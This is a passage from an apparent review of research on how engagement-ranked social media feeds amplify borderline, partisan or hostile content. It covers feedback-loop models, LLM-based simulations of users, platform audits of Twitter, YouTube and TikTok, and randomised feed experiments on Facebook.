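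By round 25, nearly all the borderline exposure in the last column goes to posts that the detector misses. Demoting detected posts more heavily would hardly help, since removing them all from the start would still leave 16 per cent. If the detector missed one post in twenty instead of one in five, the figure would fall to about 5 per cent. The loop amplifies whatever the detector cannot recognise, even if no poster is trying to evade it. A trial that stopped after five rounds would mislead, because demotion would seem to have kept borderline content almost flat.

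The model leaves out boredom, which could stop the growth. If boredom lowers r by 0.01 for each percentage point of the feed that borderline posts occupy, r reaches 1 when they occupy 20 per cent, and their share settles there. In Maruyama's terms, boredom adds a loop with one lowering link.

The model also includes no new posts. If a tenth of exposure is reserved for new posts, 1 per cent of them borderline, borderline content levels off at about 41 per cent. If a fifth is reserved, it levels off at about 4 per cent. The results differ this much because a small borderline share grows by a factor of roughly 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 a round in the first case, whereas in the second the factor is 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and only the new posts keep the share from vanishing.

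De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe creators shifting towards formats and topics that draw engagement. If this makes fresh posts borderline as often as the feed already is, they slow the growth of borderline content but do not stop it. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca also warn that a one-time correction can fail because the loop keeps running. In the simple model, a clean-up that returned borderline content to 1 per cent would set its growth back by 25 rounds.

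People also differ in how much they like borderline posts. Suppose r is 1.4 for half the users and 1 for the rest. If everyone has the same feed, the average of 1.2 applies and borderline posts reach 49 per cent of the feed, as before. If each half has a feed trained on its own behaviour, borderline posts reach 98 per cent of the first half's feed and stay at 1 per cent of the second's. The average across the platform is again about 49 per cent, so an operator who tracked only the average would not notice that half the users were seeing almost nothing but borderline posts.

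### Popularity ranking and the people who share most

The odds model takes the advantage of borderline posts as given. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026), in *Ranking for engagement*, derive a similar advantage for extreme political content from assumptions about who shares what:

- Some question has a true answer, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Users' opinions and news items are numbers scattered around the truth in bell curves.
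- Before clicking, users can see which side an item is on, but not how extreme it is. Most prefer their own side, and all are more likely to click on items near the top.
- After clicking, a user may "highlight" the item by liking or sharing it, but only if it lies within half a standard deviation of the user's own opinion. Users far from the centre are more likely to highlight at all. In the simplest version of the formula, the probability of being a user who highlights is zero at the exact centre, 39 per cent at one standard deviation and 86 per cent at two.
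- A click adds 1 to an item's popularity and a highlight adds a further η (eta). The platform ranks items by popularity.

The main proposition is that raising η increases engagement, misinformation and polarisation. Misinformation here means the average distance between the truth and the items people click on, and polarisation means the gap between what the two sides click on. The proof assumes that news items are no more widely scattered than opinions, and that an item's average rank is a linear function of its expected popularity. Germano and colleagues checked the second assumption by simulation but did not prove it.

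When η, the weight on highlights, is zero, the ranking counts only clicks. Users choose an item before they know how extreme it is, so clicks roughly follow the supply of items, most of which are close to the truth. Users highlight items after reading them, and most highlights come from people far from the centre, who pick items close to their own views. As η rises, those items move up the list, and moderate users click on them because of their position. Germano and colleagues call this "crowding out the truth". In their simulation, raising η from 0 to 100 increased misinformation from 2.4 to 3.6 and polarisation from 1.8 to 2.8.

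The direction of these changes is more reliable than their size. In the 2025 working paper of the same title, each place up the list multiplies an item's chance of a click by a factor between 1 and 2. The formula in the journal version spreads that factor over the whole list, so the top item gets less than twice the clicks of an identical item at the bottom. Both versions report the same simulation results, which are very unlikely to be correct for both formulas.

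The result also depends heavily on who highlights. In the working paper's case where people of all opinions are equally likely to highlight, raising η still increases engagement but reduces misinformation and polarisation, because most people are close to the truth and highlight items close to their own views. To justify their main assumption, Germano and colleagues cite data that Bakshy and colleagues published in 2015 on more than 10 million American Facebook users. Shares of political and other "hard" news were concentrated at the two ideological extremes, while shares of sport and entertainment were not. The same weight on sharing could therefore be harmful for political news but not for entertainment.

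A less visible assumption is that opinions centre on the truth. When most people are wrong about a question, an item far from the average opinion may be accurate, so extremity is no longer a reliable sign of misinformation.

Germano and colleagues propose taxing each highlight to discourage the platform from setting a high η. In their model every user clicks on exactly one item, so total clicks are fixed and the platform can gain only from extra highlights. A tax smaller than the value of a highlight to the platform therefore leaves η unchanged, and a larger one makes the platform cut η to zero. A real tax might work more gradually, but the model gives no reason to expect that.

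### A test with people

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Germano and Gómez, later tried a version of the model on human participants. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, they showed Americans ten articles about the same event, from outlets ranging from far left to far right. Each participant clicked on one article and then reported whether they would like or share it. The topics were immigration, climate change, vaccination and gender policy.

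The model depends on three habits, and a first experiment with 432 people and randomly ordered lists found all of them. Clicks rose by a factor of about 1.09 with each higher place in the list, making the top of a list of ten about 2.2 times as attractive as the bottom. People also preferred articles that matched their own position. Those at the extremes said they would like or share about half of what they clicked on, compared with 30 to 40 per cent for moderates and centrists. This difference is much smaller than in the formula of Germano and colleagues, in which someone at the exact centre never likes or shares anything.

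In the second experiment, the choices of earlier participants determined the order in which later ones saw the articles. The researchers randomly assigned 1,534 people to one of two ranking rules. The neutral rule counted everybody's clicks and ignored highlights. The other rule counted each highlight as 100 extra clicks and ranked articles separately for left, centre and right, using only each group's own behaviour. Under this rule, people on the left and right clicked about 20 per cent more on extreme articles from their own side and 15 to 20 per cent less on centrist ones. Centrists' clicks did not change significantly. Centrist articles ranked 2.4 on average under the neutral rule, but 3.9 in the list for the left and 5.5 in the one for the right.

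This is good evidence that such a loop can occur with real people, although the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Each combination of topic and rule had only three lists, and clicks within a list influence one another. Tests on blocks of 10 to 50 clicks gave the same pattern of significant results as tests on single clicks, but three lists are too few for a test that treats each list as a single data point. The increase in extreme clicks was not significant for climate change, and the gap between left and right did not grow for gender policy.

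The experiment changed two settings at once, both of which an operator controls, so it cannot separate the effect of the weight on highlights from that of personalisation. Simulations using the habits measured in the first experiment suggest that personalisation matters more, especially for the gap between left and right. The working paper has a similar proposition, that personalisation increases engagement and polarisation but hardly affects misinformation. However, participants had to click on something, every article was about a contentious subject, and nobody measured whether participants' opinions changed.

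### When tastes and data move too

The models described so far keep people's tastes fixed while the feed changes. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang et al., 2019) lets tastes change too. In its model, a user's interest in an item grows after a click and fades when the user passes over it, and the recommender uses those responses to decide what to show next. The paper calls the loop degenerate if interests eventually drift without limit from where they began. Even a recommender that predicts interests perfectly can cause this drift quickly, because it keeps showing people what they are already most likely to click on. Showing some items at random and steadily adding new ones both slow the drift. Unlimited drift is an idealisation, and how much a click changes a person's interest has to be measured.

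*Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo and colleagues, gives a general theory of predictions that change the data they are meant to predict. Suppose a type of post would get an engagement rate of 2 per cent without special placement, and each point of predicted engagement adds half a point to the real rate because the platform ranks the post higher. If the model predicts 2, the real rate is 3. After retraining, it predicts 3 and the real rate is 3.5, and with further retraining both settle at 4. Perdomo and colleagues call a model at this point performatively stable, meaning that it is the best model for the data its own predictions produce. They proved that repeated retraining converges on a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the predictions and the measure of error is smooth and strongly convex. In the example, this requires each predicted point to add less than one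 real point. An engineer who compares predictions with outcomes at the stable point finds no error, although the platform's ranking produced half of the engagement. Models of predictive policing have a similar structure, since police record more crime where the software sends them.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated users with known preferences and retrained recommenders on behaviour that earlier recommendations had influenced. The users' choices became more alike than their preferences warranted, and the users were no better off. This is consistent with the models in which two sides drift apart, because people can become more like their own side and less like the other at the same time. De Pasquale and colleagues describe how members of groups that a model predicts poorly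 get less relevant recommendations and engage less, so the system has less data from which to improve.

### A simulated network without a complex ranking

All these models need equations to describe how users behave. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) instead used a language model, a program that generates text in response to instructions. They created 500 users with profiles drawn from an American election survey, including party, age and interests. In each of 10,000 steps, one user, simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, could post about a news item, repost something or follow somebody.

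The resulting network showed three patterns that people often complain about on social media. About 92 per cent of follows stayed within the user's own political group. The most popular tenth of users had 75 to 80 per cent of all followers, and a tenth of the posts got 90 per cent of the reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in follower numbers, and in one of the five runs it was only 0.01.

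Larooij and Törnberg's simulation shows that these problems can arise without a complex ranking that learns each user's tastes. It does not support their broader conclusion that the problems can arise "in the absence of recommendation algorithms or engagement optimization". Each timeline held five posts from accounts the user followed and five popular posts from strangers, and picking strangers' posts by popularity is a crude engagement ranking.

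The variant that showed strangers' posts newest first is a better test of ranking's effect. In that variant, the most-followed user had 56 followers on average instead of 203. The Gini coefficient for followers, which is 0 when everybody has the same number and close to 1 when one user has them all, fell from 0.83 to 0.51. Popularity ranking therefore caused much of the concentration in this network. The political separation was no weaker without popularity ranking, so it must have come from the simulated users' own choices about whom to follow and repost.

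The correlation between partisanship and influence became stronger without popularity ranking. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more in a neutral feed. The change could also be statistical. With popularity ranking, a few users who happen to do well early gain enormous influence, which obscures any small advantage that partisans have. Without it, the same advantage is easier to see in a correlation. The results are weak evidence that chronological feeds favour extremists, because they do not show which explanation is right.

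Of the five other changes they tried, only favouring posts that scored well for empathy and reasoning substantially weakened the link between partisanship and influence. This also reduced follows within the same political group to about 87 per cent, but it concentrated attention on a small set of high-scoring posts. Giving less room to heavily reposted content made attention somewhat more equal. Showing people more posts from the other party did little, because they kept engaging with their own side, and hiding biographies or follower counts did not change the overall pattern either.

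Larooij and Törnberg trace the problems to reposting. People repost what moves them, their followers discover new accounts through those reposts, and the accounts those followers then follow determine what they see next. If this is right, removing a ranking algorithm would leave part of the loop in place, along with some of the effects critics attribute to ranking. The operator would still bear some responsibility for them, because it also decided to have a repost button and to display strangers' posts.

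### How far simulated users can be trusted

A simulated network that looks realistic may still work differently from a real one. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) notes that many studies check their simulations only by asking people whether the behaviour seems plausible, or by comparing overall statistics. Neither test establishes that the simulated users act as real individuals do. Very unequal follower counts, for example, arise in many systems where attention attracts more attention, so reproducing them does little to explain why they occur on X.

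Details that should not matter can change a simulation's outcome. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. The researchers described the same character in either a paragraph or a bulleted list. With GPT-5.2, the list reduced cooperation by 76 percentage points. Changing the format shifted cooperation by about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 in DeepSeek-V3.2.

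Their simulated social network of 100 users was steadier. Changing how much users remembered, or how often they were active, had no significant effect. Doubling the feed from five posts to ten raised the share of interaction between users on the same side from 54 to 57 per cent. Larooij and Törnberg repeated their basic simulation with two other language models and saw the same broad patterns, which partly addresses this worry. They did not report doing so for the six changes, whose results bear most directly on ranking.

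Simulated users are particularly poor at imitating hostility. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) reports that they have difficulty reproducing toxic behaviour, and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) reports that they often drift towards consensus where people on social media would keep arguing. Developers train most language models to be agreeable, so a simulation in which hostile posts fail to spread may reflect that training more than the effects of the feed. Simulations may also exaggerate partisanship, because a language model told to play a Republican or a Democrat may act out a stereotype and follow its party more loyally than a voter would.

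The best way to check a simulation is to compare its results with real people's behavior, but few simulations have been checked this way. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) gave 13,835 simulated users feeds of 40 real posts and tested ways to interest them in news. With unchanged feeds, users engaged with news 0.027 times per step. Replacing two posts with news raised this to 0.227, and moving those two posts to the top of the feed raised it to 1.618. An earlier experiment that added news to real people's feeds found an effect in the same direction and of similar size relative to the amount of news added. However, that experiment measured what people watched, while the simulation counted likes, comments, reposts and follows.

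That comparison covers adding news but not moving it up, which had by far the larger effect. Position alone made a sevenfold difference to the simulated users. Among the human participants studied by D'Ignazi and colleagues, the top of a list of ten was only about 2.2 times as attractive as the bottom. The tasks were too different for an exact comparison, but a language model receives all 40 posts at once and does not scroll, so there is little reason to expect it to respond to position as people do. Li and colleagues recommend using such simulations to choose which changes to test on people, not to replace those tests.

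## Audits: what ranked feeds select

Researchers have to look at real feeds to learn what a working platform selects, and outside researchers do this in two main ways. Some recruit users to install a browser extension that copies their ranked feed, then compare it with the chronological feed the same person would have had at that moment. Others run automated test accounts.

Volunteers have real histories and follow lists that scripted accounts can't reproduce, but they are limited to people willing to install a researcher's extension, and few of them are extremists. With test accounts, researchers can fix the history, vary one thing at a time and study kinds of users who rarely volunteer. But researchers also have to decide how the accounts behave, and those choices can be unrealistic. In one large YouTube audit, the accounts watched a hundred political videos in a row for 30 seconds each,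 which people don't do.

### Ranked and chronological feeds on Twitter

When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it left a randomly chosen group of users on the chronological feed and kept them there for years. *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (Huszár et al., 2022), written partly by Twitter employees, compares how far elected politicians' tweets reached in this group and among users with ranked feeds. In six of the seven countries studied, ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. The study found no evidence that ranking favoured the far left or far right over moderates.

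The study's baseline is better than any that outsiders could build. Twitter randomly assigned people to it, and their follow lists developed without a ranked home feed, which avoids much of the problem that Lum and Lazovich found with chronological baselines. But the study sorted tweets by party, not tone, so it can't show whether ranking favours hostility.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) measured the tone of tweets. In February 2023 the team recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed (the chronological feed). A browser extension hid the page while it collected the tweets, so nobody saw them in advance. Participants rated the tweets from both feeds in random order. The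 table gives the average difference between the two feeds in standard deviations, which measure how much ratings vary within the chronological feed.

| | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
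| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If anger ratings followed a bell curve, a typical ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68 per cent of chronological ones. GPT-4, a language model, rated the same tweets with similar results. With the ranked feed, readers reported more of every emotion in the survey: anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness. The researchers had expected them to be happier and less angry, since a platform wants people to come back.

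The last two rows matter most for telling whether a feed full of angry politics reflects the ranking or what people want. When the researchers asked about individual tweets, people wanted the political tweets from the ranked feed less than those from the chronological feed, though some may have given the answer they thought they ought to give. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the ranked feed, so time spent is an unreliable guide to what people say they want from political posts.

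The ranked feed could also include tweets from accounts participants did not follow, which the baseline excluded. The differences between the feeds therefore reflect both how the operator ordered posts and its decision to include those accounts. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users as a whole.

Milli and colleagues also tested a feed made up of the ten tweets each person said they most wanted to see, from a pool of about 20. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement-ranked one. However, nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents, and nearly all of the fall in hostility from dropping attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before, so ranking by what people say they want to see may well reduce only the hostility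 aimed at their own side.

Changing how ties were broken removed most of this side effect. Readers could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", so many tweets tied, and the first version broke ties at random. When the researchers instead favoured tied tweets without hostility to an out-group, hostile content fell sharply and readers did not see more of their own side. This suggests that the side effect depends on how an operator uses people's answers. However, the pool of tweets was tiny, and half of it had already been selected by engagement ranking. A platform with thousands of candidates might find civil posts from opponents that readers would welcome.

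### Replies as a sign of interest

People may not endorse their feed because the ranking treats different reactions as the same kind of interest. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined this explanation with 715 American users of X in the autumn of 2024. They used a standard psychological scheme of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and societal security. Participants stated their own values, and a language model labelled the values expressed in posts.

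The study examined which posts from accounts that people followed were promoted by the ranked "For You" feed. It compared the order of the promoted values with the order of each user's own values, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Posts from followed accounts fitted users' values moderately well, with a correlation of 0.302, but the posts that the ranking promoted from among them did not, with a correlation of −0.150.

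| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the ranking promotes | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to argue. In the code that X published in 2023, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Replies were only 6.8 per cent of the reactions in the study, but at 27 times the weight they would have made up about two-thirds of the total if all the other reactions had been likes. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which Democrats reply to posts they object to, the model predicts more replies to such posts, and the feed shows more of them.

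The mismatch between Democrats' values and what the ranking promotes is fairly well supported. A second, preregistered study found it again, at −0.199, while the figure for Republicans became slightly positive. The evidence about replies is much weaker. Of 961 reactions by 149 people, only 6.8 per cent, or about 65, were replies, and these were split between two parties. That is too few to be confident of the sign for either. Posts that were popular across X also fitted Republican values better than Democratic ones, so a ranking that favours popular posts could produce the same gap without any angry replies from Democrats.

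X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, nevertheless confirmed part of the mechanism. In a response quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait" and that the company knew people who replied angrily were shown more of it. A month before that response, X had multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by a user's friends. Bier said this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude but gave no data.

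The fix doesn't require X to recognise anger. People presumably argue with strangers more than with friends, so the relationship is a rough proxy for the tone of the reply. Strangers' posts keep their old scores, but friends' posts move above them.

Lowering the value of every reply could hurt mainstream sources more than unreliable ones. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, treat replies as a sign of thought, because writing one takes more effort than a like or repost. From a collection of 40 million tweets about the 2024 American election, they labelled about 2 per cent by the reliability of the websites the tweets linked to. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33 per cent of all replies, reposts and quotes for unreliable sources, compared with 46 per cent for mainstream sources.

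Their objection is to the weighted sum itself, in which enough likes and reposts can make up for a lack of replies. Take two invented tweets and X's 2023 weights of 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like:

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a repost | Chance of a reply | Points from replies | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| Tweet B | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.675 | 0.775 |

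The totals are almost equal, although A's score comes mostly from quick reactions and B's from replies. Li and Gao propose a gate that shrinks a tweet's whole score when its predicted replies and quotes fall below a threshold. With a threshold between 0.27 and 0.675, A would lose more than B.

They tested the gate in a simulation based on X's published code. Tweets linking to unreliable sources lost 3 to 8 per cent of their share of exposure, depending on the threshold. Halving the reply weight slightly helped these tweets relative to mainstream ones. About three-quarters of the 2,083 sets of weights they tried also helped these tweets. In August 2026, X published new weights that cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5, but these made no significant difference in the simulation.

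The simulation does not establish the premise in the paper's title. By X's own view counts, tweets linking to unreliable sources received on average only about a third as many views as those linking to mainstream ones. The change Li and Gao call narrowing the gap therefore increases a lead that mainstream sources already had. Their simulated ranking also used 18 features of the tweet, its author and the time of day, but none of the reader, so it cannot represent a feed that shows someone a post because they tend to argue with such posts.

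The two studies are compatible if a reply can be both effortful and hostile. A carefully argued news report and a calculated insult may each draw a long answer. Reducing the weight on replies might then show people fewer fights but more unreliable links, while a gate that requires replies might do the reverse. No single reply weight can separate friendly replies from angry ones, so an operator can either choose between these outcomes or look for a signal that does.

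### The dispute over YouTube

A 2018 New York Times essay called YouTube "the great radicalizer", amid worry that each recommendation would be a little more extreme than the last. Early research seemed to support this worry. Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) found that many users moved from moderate channels to extreme ones, and another team estimated a 6.3 per cent chance of reaching a problematic video from a moderate starting point. But Ledwich and Zaitsev (2020) found little sign that the recommendations led viewers towards extremism.

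These studies could not establish whether people who moved to extreme channels were following recommendations or their own curiosity. Most test accounts of the period had no viewing history, so YouTube had no basis for personalising their recommendations. *Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube and problematic content, reports the same problem in most of the field. Many studies moved from video to video by picking recommendations at random, which shows how videos are connected but not what YouTube would recommend to a particular viewer.

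For *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues built watch histories for 100,000 test accounts, each from 100 videos representing one of five political positions. They then recorded each account's homepage and followed the "up next" recommendation 20 times in a row.

YouTube tailored its homepage to the accounts' politics. The first video there was very left-wing for 58 per cent of the very left-wing accounts, and very right-wing for 65.5 per cent of the very right-wing ones. But the recommendations hardly became more extreme as the accounts followed them. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average video that matched an account's politics moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very left-wing accounts and from 0.77 to 0.79 for the very right-wing ones.

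Haroon and colleagues also counted recommendations to 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had classed as conspiratorial, radical or otherwise problematic. These channels' share of recommendations rose from 1.2 per cent at the first step to 2.5 per cent at the tenth and then declined. About 36 per cent of accounts met at least one such recommendation. The low shares largely account for that figure, although it sounds far more alarming. With an independent 2 per cent chance at each of 20 steps, 33 per cent of accounts would meet at least one.

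The political leaning of an account's viewing history explains only part of this. Accounts trained on centrist videos received 16,101 of these recommendations, compared with 22,146 for the very right-wing accounts. The list includes QAnon and white-identity channels, but also socialist and religious conservative channels, many of which break no rules and few norms. The result is reasonable evidence that YouTube led some viewers to channels they had not asked for, but weaker evidence that it amplified deviance.

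A second audit in the same year reached a nearly opposite political conclusion. Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023), in *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, ran 360 accounts on mobile phones and found that recommendations pulled accounts away from both extremes, and more strongly from the far right than from the far left. For accounts with no history, 42 per cent of the recommended news and politics videos were left-wing and 6 per cent were right-wing. In the audit by Haroon and colleagues, accounts trained on centrist videos received more right-wing than left-wing recommendations.

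The two teams defined left and right differently. Haroon and colleagues scored a video by the politics of the Twitter users who had shared it, while Ibrahim and colleagues relied on existing lists of political channels. A hunting video shared mostly by conservatives could count as right-wing under the first method and have no label under the second. Both teams found that YouTube responds to a user's political viewing history. The direction of its overall lean depends on where each team placed the centre, and neither audit can show that its centre is correct.

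### A real viewer as the baseline

Neither of these audits shows what a real viewer would have watched instead. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to supply that comparison from the records of a large panel of American desktop users. They chose 125 viewing histories, with far more heavy viewers of far-right material than a random sample would contain. For each history, the procedure was as follows:

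1. Four test accounts watch the same 60 videos that the real person watched, so YouTube has the same information about each.
2. One account continues with the next 60 videos that the person actually watched.
3. The other three follow recommendations for 60 videos. One always takes the top "up next" suggestion, one picks at random from the sidebar, and one picks at random from the homepage.
4. The researchers subtract the average partisanship of what each rule-following account watched from that of the account copying the person.

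The accounts that followed recommendations ended up watching less partisan material than the real people had. The gap was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right content in a person's history. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003, on a scale where channels have a standard deviation of 0.08. Thirty extra far-right videos would widen it by 0.06 to 0.09, roughly one standard deviation. A test on far-left viewers gave similar results.

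The team also tested what happens when a viewer of far-right videos switches to moderate ones. Far-right suggestions disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 moderate videos, regardless of how long the viewer's far-right history was, but a small share remained on the homepage after 90. A burst of far-right viewing also didn't cause a disproportionate shift in YouTube's recommendations. After several far-right videos in a row, real people went on to watch more partisan material than accounts that followed the recommendations.

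This contradicts Haroon and colleagues less than it seems to, because the baselines differ. Suppose far-right videos make up 1 per cent of what the average person watches, 40 per cent of what one heavy viewer watches, and 15 per cent of what YouTube suggests to that viewer. YouTube has then amplified far-right videos fifteenfold relative to the average person's viewing, but reduced them by more than half relative to the viewer's own choices.

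Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that individual preference mostly determines what people watch. Their evidence is strong against the idea that YouTube pushes passive viewers to the extremes, at least since 2019, when the company changed its recommendations. It is weaker on what people would watch without recommendations, because the real viewers chose videos with YouTube's suggestions in front of them. If three of the 20 suggestions on every page are far-right, a viewer who always picks one of those three will watch only far-right videos, even though the average suggestion is moderate. The subtraction counts all of that viewing as preference, although YouTube may have suggested every video the viewer chose.

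### Test accounts on TikTok and X

TikTok gives users fewer ways to choose for themselves, since most viewing happens in a "For You" feed that plays one recommended video after another. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (Baumann, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured how fast the feed adapts to a user's interests. The test accounts used a language model to decide whether each video was about gaming or food. When a video matched an account's assigned interest, the account watched it again, liked it and followed its creator.

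TikTok's feed adapted quickly to each account's interest. Matching videos became markedly more frequent after an average of 66 videos for gaming, or 22 minutes at 20 seconds a video, and 140 for food. Over the whole run, gaming made up 67 per cent of the feed for accounts interested in gaming, and food made up 52 per cent for those interested in food. As the share of matching videos rose, fewer new hashtags appeared in the feed.

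Accounts with both interests reacted to gaming and food in the same way, but in a statistical model of their feeds, gaming took up 49 per cent and food 18 per cent. This could happen without TikTok choosing to favour gaming. It may have had more suitable gaming videos, or predicted longer viewing for them. The audit cannot show which explanation is right, and it did not test harmful interests.

*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 successful runs over 27 weeks with test accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia. The accounts watched up to 400 Democratic or Republican videos, or none, and then spent six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. Republican-trained accounts received about 11.5 per cent more content from their own side than Democratic-trained accounts did, and Democratic-trained accounts received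 about 7.5 per cent more from the other side.

Most of that second difference came from videos attacking the account's own party. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2 per cent of those shown to Democratic-trained accounts, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8 per cent of those shown to Republican-trained accounts. Videos praising the opposing party were about equally rare for both groups, at 2.9 and 2.3 per cent. Both groups were also shown more attacks on the opposing party than praise for their own.

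The researchers built 48 models of what the feed would look like if public measures such as likes, comments and follower counts determined it, and none explained the skew. They had no access to private measures such as how long people watch, which TikTok reportedly predicts. In the training videos, eight of the 12 Democratic sources were office-holders' official accounts, while the Republican sources were more often independent creators. If TikTok groups viewers by the kind of creator they watch, part of the skew may reflect that difference instead of party. The researchers could classify only the recommendations that had an English transcript, roughly one-quarter of the total.

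*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2025) used 120 test accounts on X around the same election to study the posts from strangers that X added to each feed. Left-leaning and right-leaning accounts both saw more from their own side and less from the other, and a few very popular accounts supplied many of the added posts for everyone. New accounts' feeds leaned right. This fits Epstein and colleagues' finding that posts popular across the platform suit Republicans better, although neither study can separate the effect of X's ranking from that of what people on X were posting and liking.

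### Why the audits disagree

The audits disagree partly because some measure averages and others measure extremes. Only 1.12 per cent of the histories in the YouTube panel were mainly far-right, and a sample of 806 people with the same proportion would include about nine such viewers. If a ranking tripled hostile content for that 1 per cent, from 10 to 30 per cent of what they saw, and changed nothing for anyone else, the average would rise by about 0.2 percentage points. An audit of 806 volunteers would almost certainly miss that rise. Yet 1 per cent of YouTube's active users in the United States is more than 2.5 million people.

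An audit's results depend just as much on how its test accounts behave. An account that accepts every recommendation measures where the platform leads a passive user. One that rewatches, likes and follows everything on a single subject measures how much of that subject the platform will recommend to an unusually determined user. Most people fall somewhere between the two, and they also skip, search and arrive from links elsewhere. The same recommender can look moderate in an audit that uses the first kind of account and dangerous in one that uses the second. If 10 per cent of suggestions are extreme, the passive account watches 10 per cent extreme content, while an account that seeks out extreme videos may find one on every page and then receive more.

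Scripts may also fail to send the signals they are meant to send. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes about nine months of labour spent trying to repeat earlier work. The team checked their accounts' data, which they obtained under European data protection law, and found signs that TikTok's recommender may not have used explicit actions, such as likes, in some set-ups. If likes seem to have no effect in an audit, the reason might therefore be how TikTok ranks videos, or only that TikTok did not count the script's likes.

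The repeated audit's results also differed significantly from those of three years before. Platforms change their code, creators change what they post, and an outsider who sees a different feed usually can't tell which change caused it. Milli and colleagues measured Twitter in February 2023, before X changed its treatment of replies. YouTube said that its changes in 2019 reduced viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50 to 70 per cent, so the early reports that its recommendations led towards radical content and the later finding that they had a moderating effect could both be right. Nobody outside the company can check this, because the 2018 recommender no longer exists.

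## Randomised experiments: what changes when the feed is changed

An audit records what a feed contains, but it can't show how reading the feed affects people. To measure that, researchers have to randomly assign users to either a changed feed or an unchanged one. Most of these trials have looked for effects on affective polarisation, meaning dislike of the other party and its supporters. They usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate their warmth towards a group from 0 to 100 degrees.

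### Switching ranking off on Facebook and Instagram

In the best-known trial, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics to alter the feeds of consenting users during the 2020 American election. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that users moved to a chronological feed for three months spent about 21 per cent less time on Facebook, or 11 per cent less on Instagram, than users who kept the ranked feed.

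Users with the chronological feed also saw more political content on both platforms. On Facebook, they saw more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that uncivil content fell by almost half. But the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds.

Even so, the surveys detected no change in affective polarisation, views on political issues or political knowledge. For affective polarisation on Facebook, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from about −0.03 to +0.03 standard deviations. Affective polarisation in the United States has risen by about 1.1 standard deviations in forty years, or just under 0.03 a year, so the trial ruled out an effect larger than roughly one year of that rise, but not a smaller one, which might still matter if it accumulated.

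Other trials in the same project had similar results, and none detected a change in polarisation. One removed reshared posts from people's feeds, and another cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports a trial that removed political advertisements. Iyer lists several explanations that the researchers offered. Three months may be too short, and politics is a small part of what most people see on Facebook. Everybody else also still had a ranked feed, so a chronological feed was full of posts that friends had seen in their ranked feeds and then shared.

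### The emergency measures of 2020

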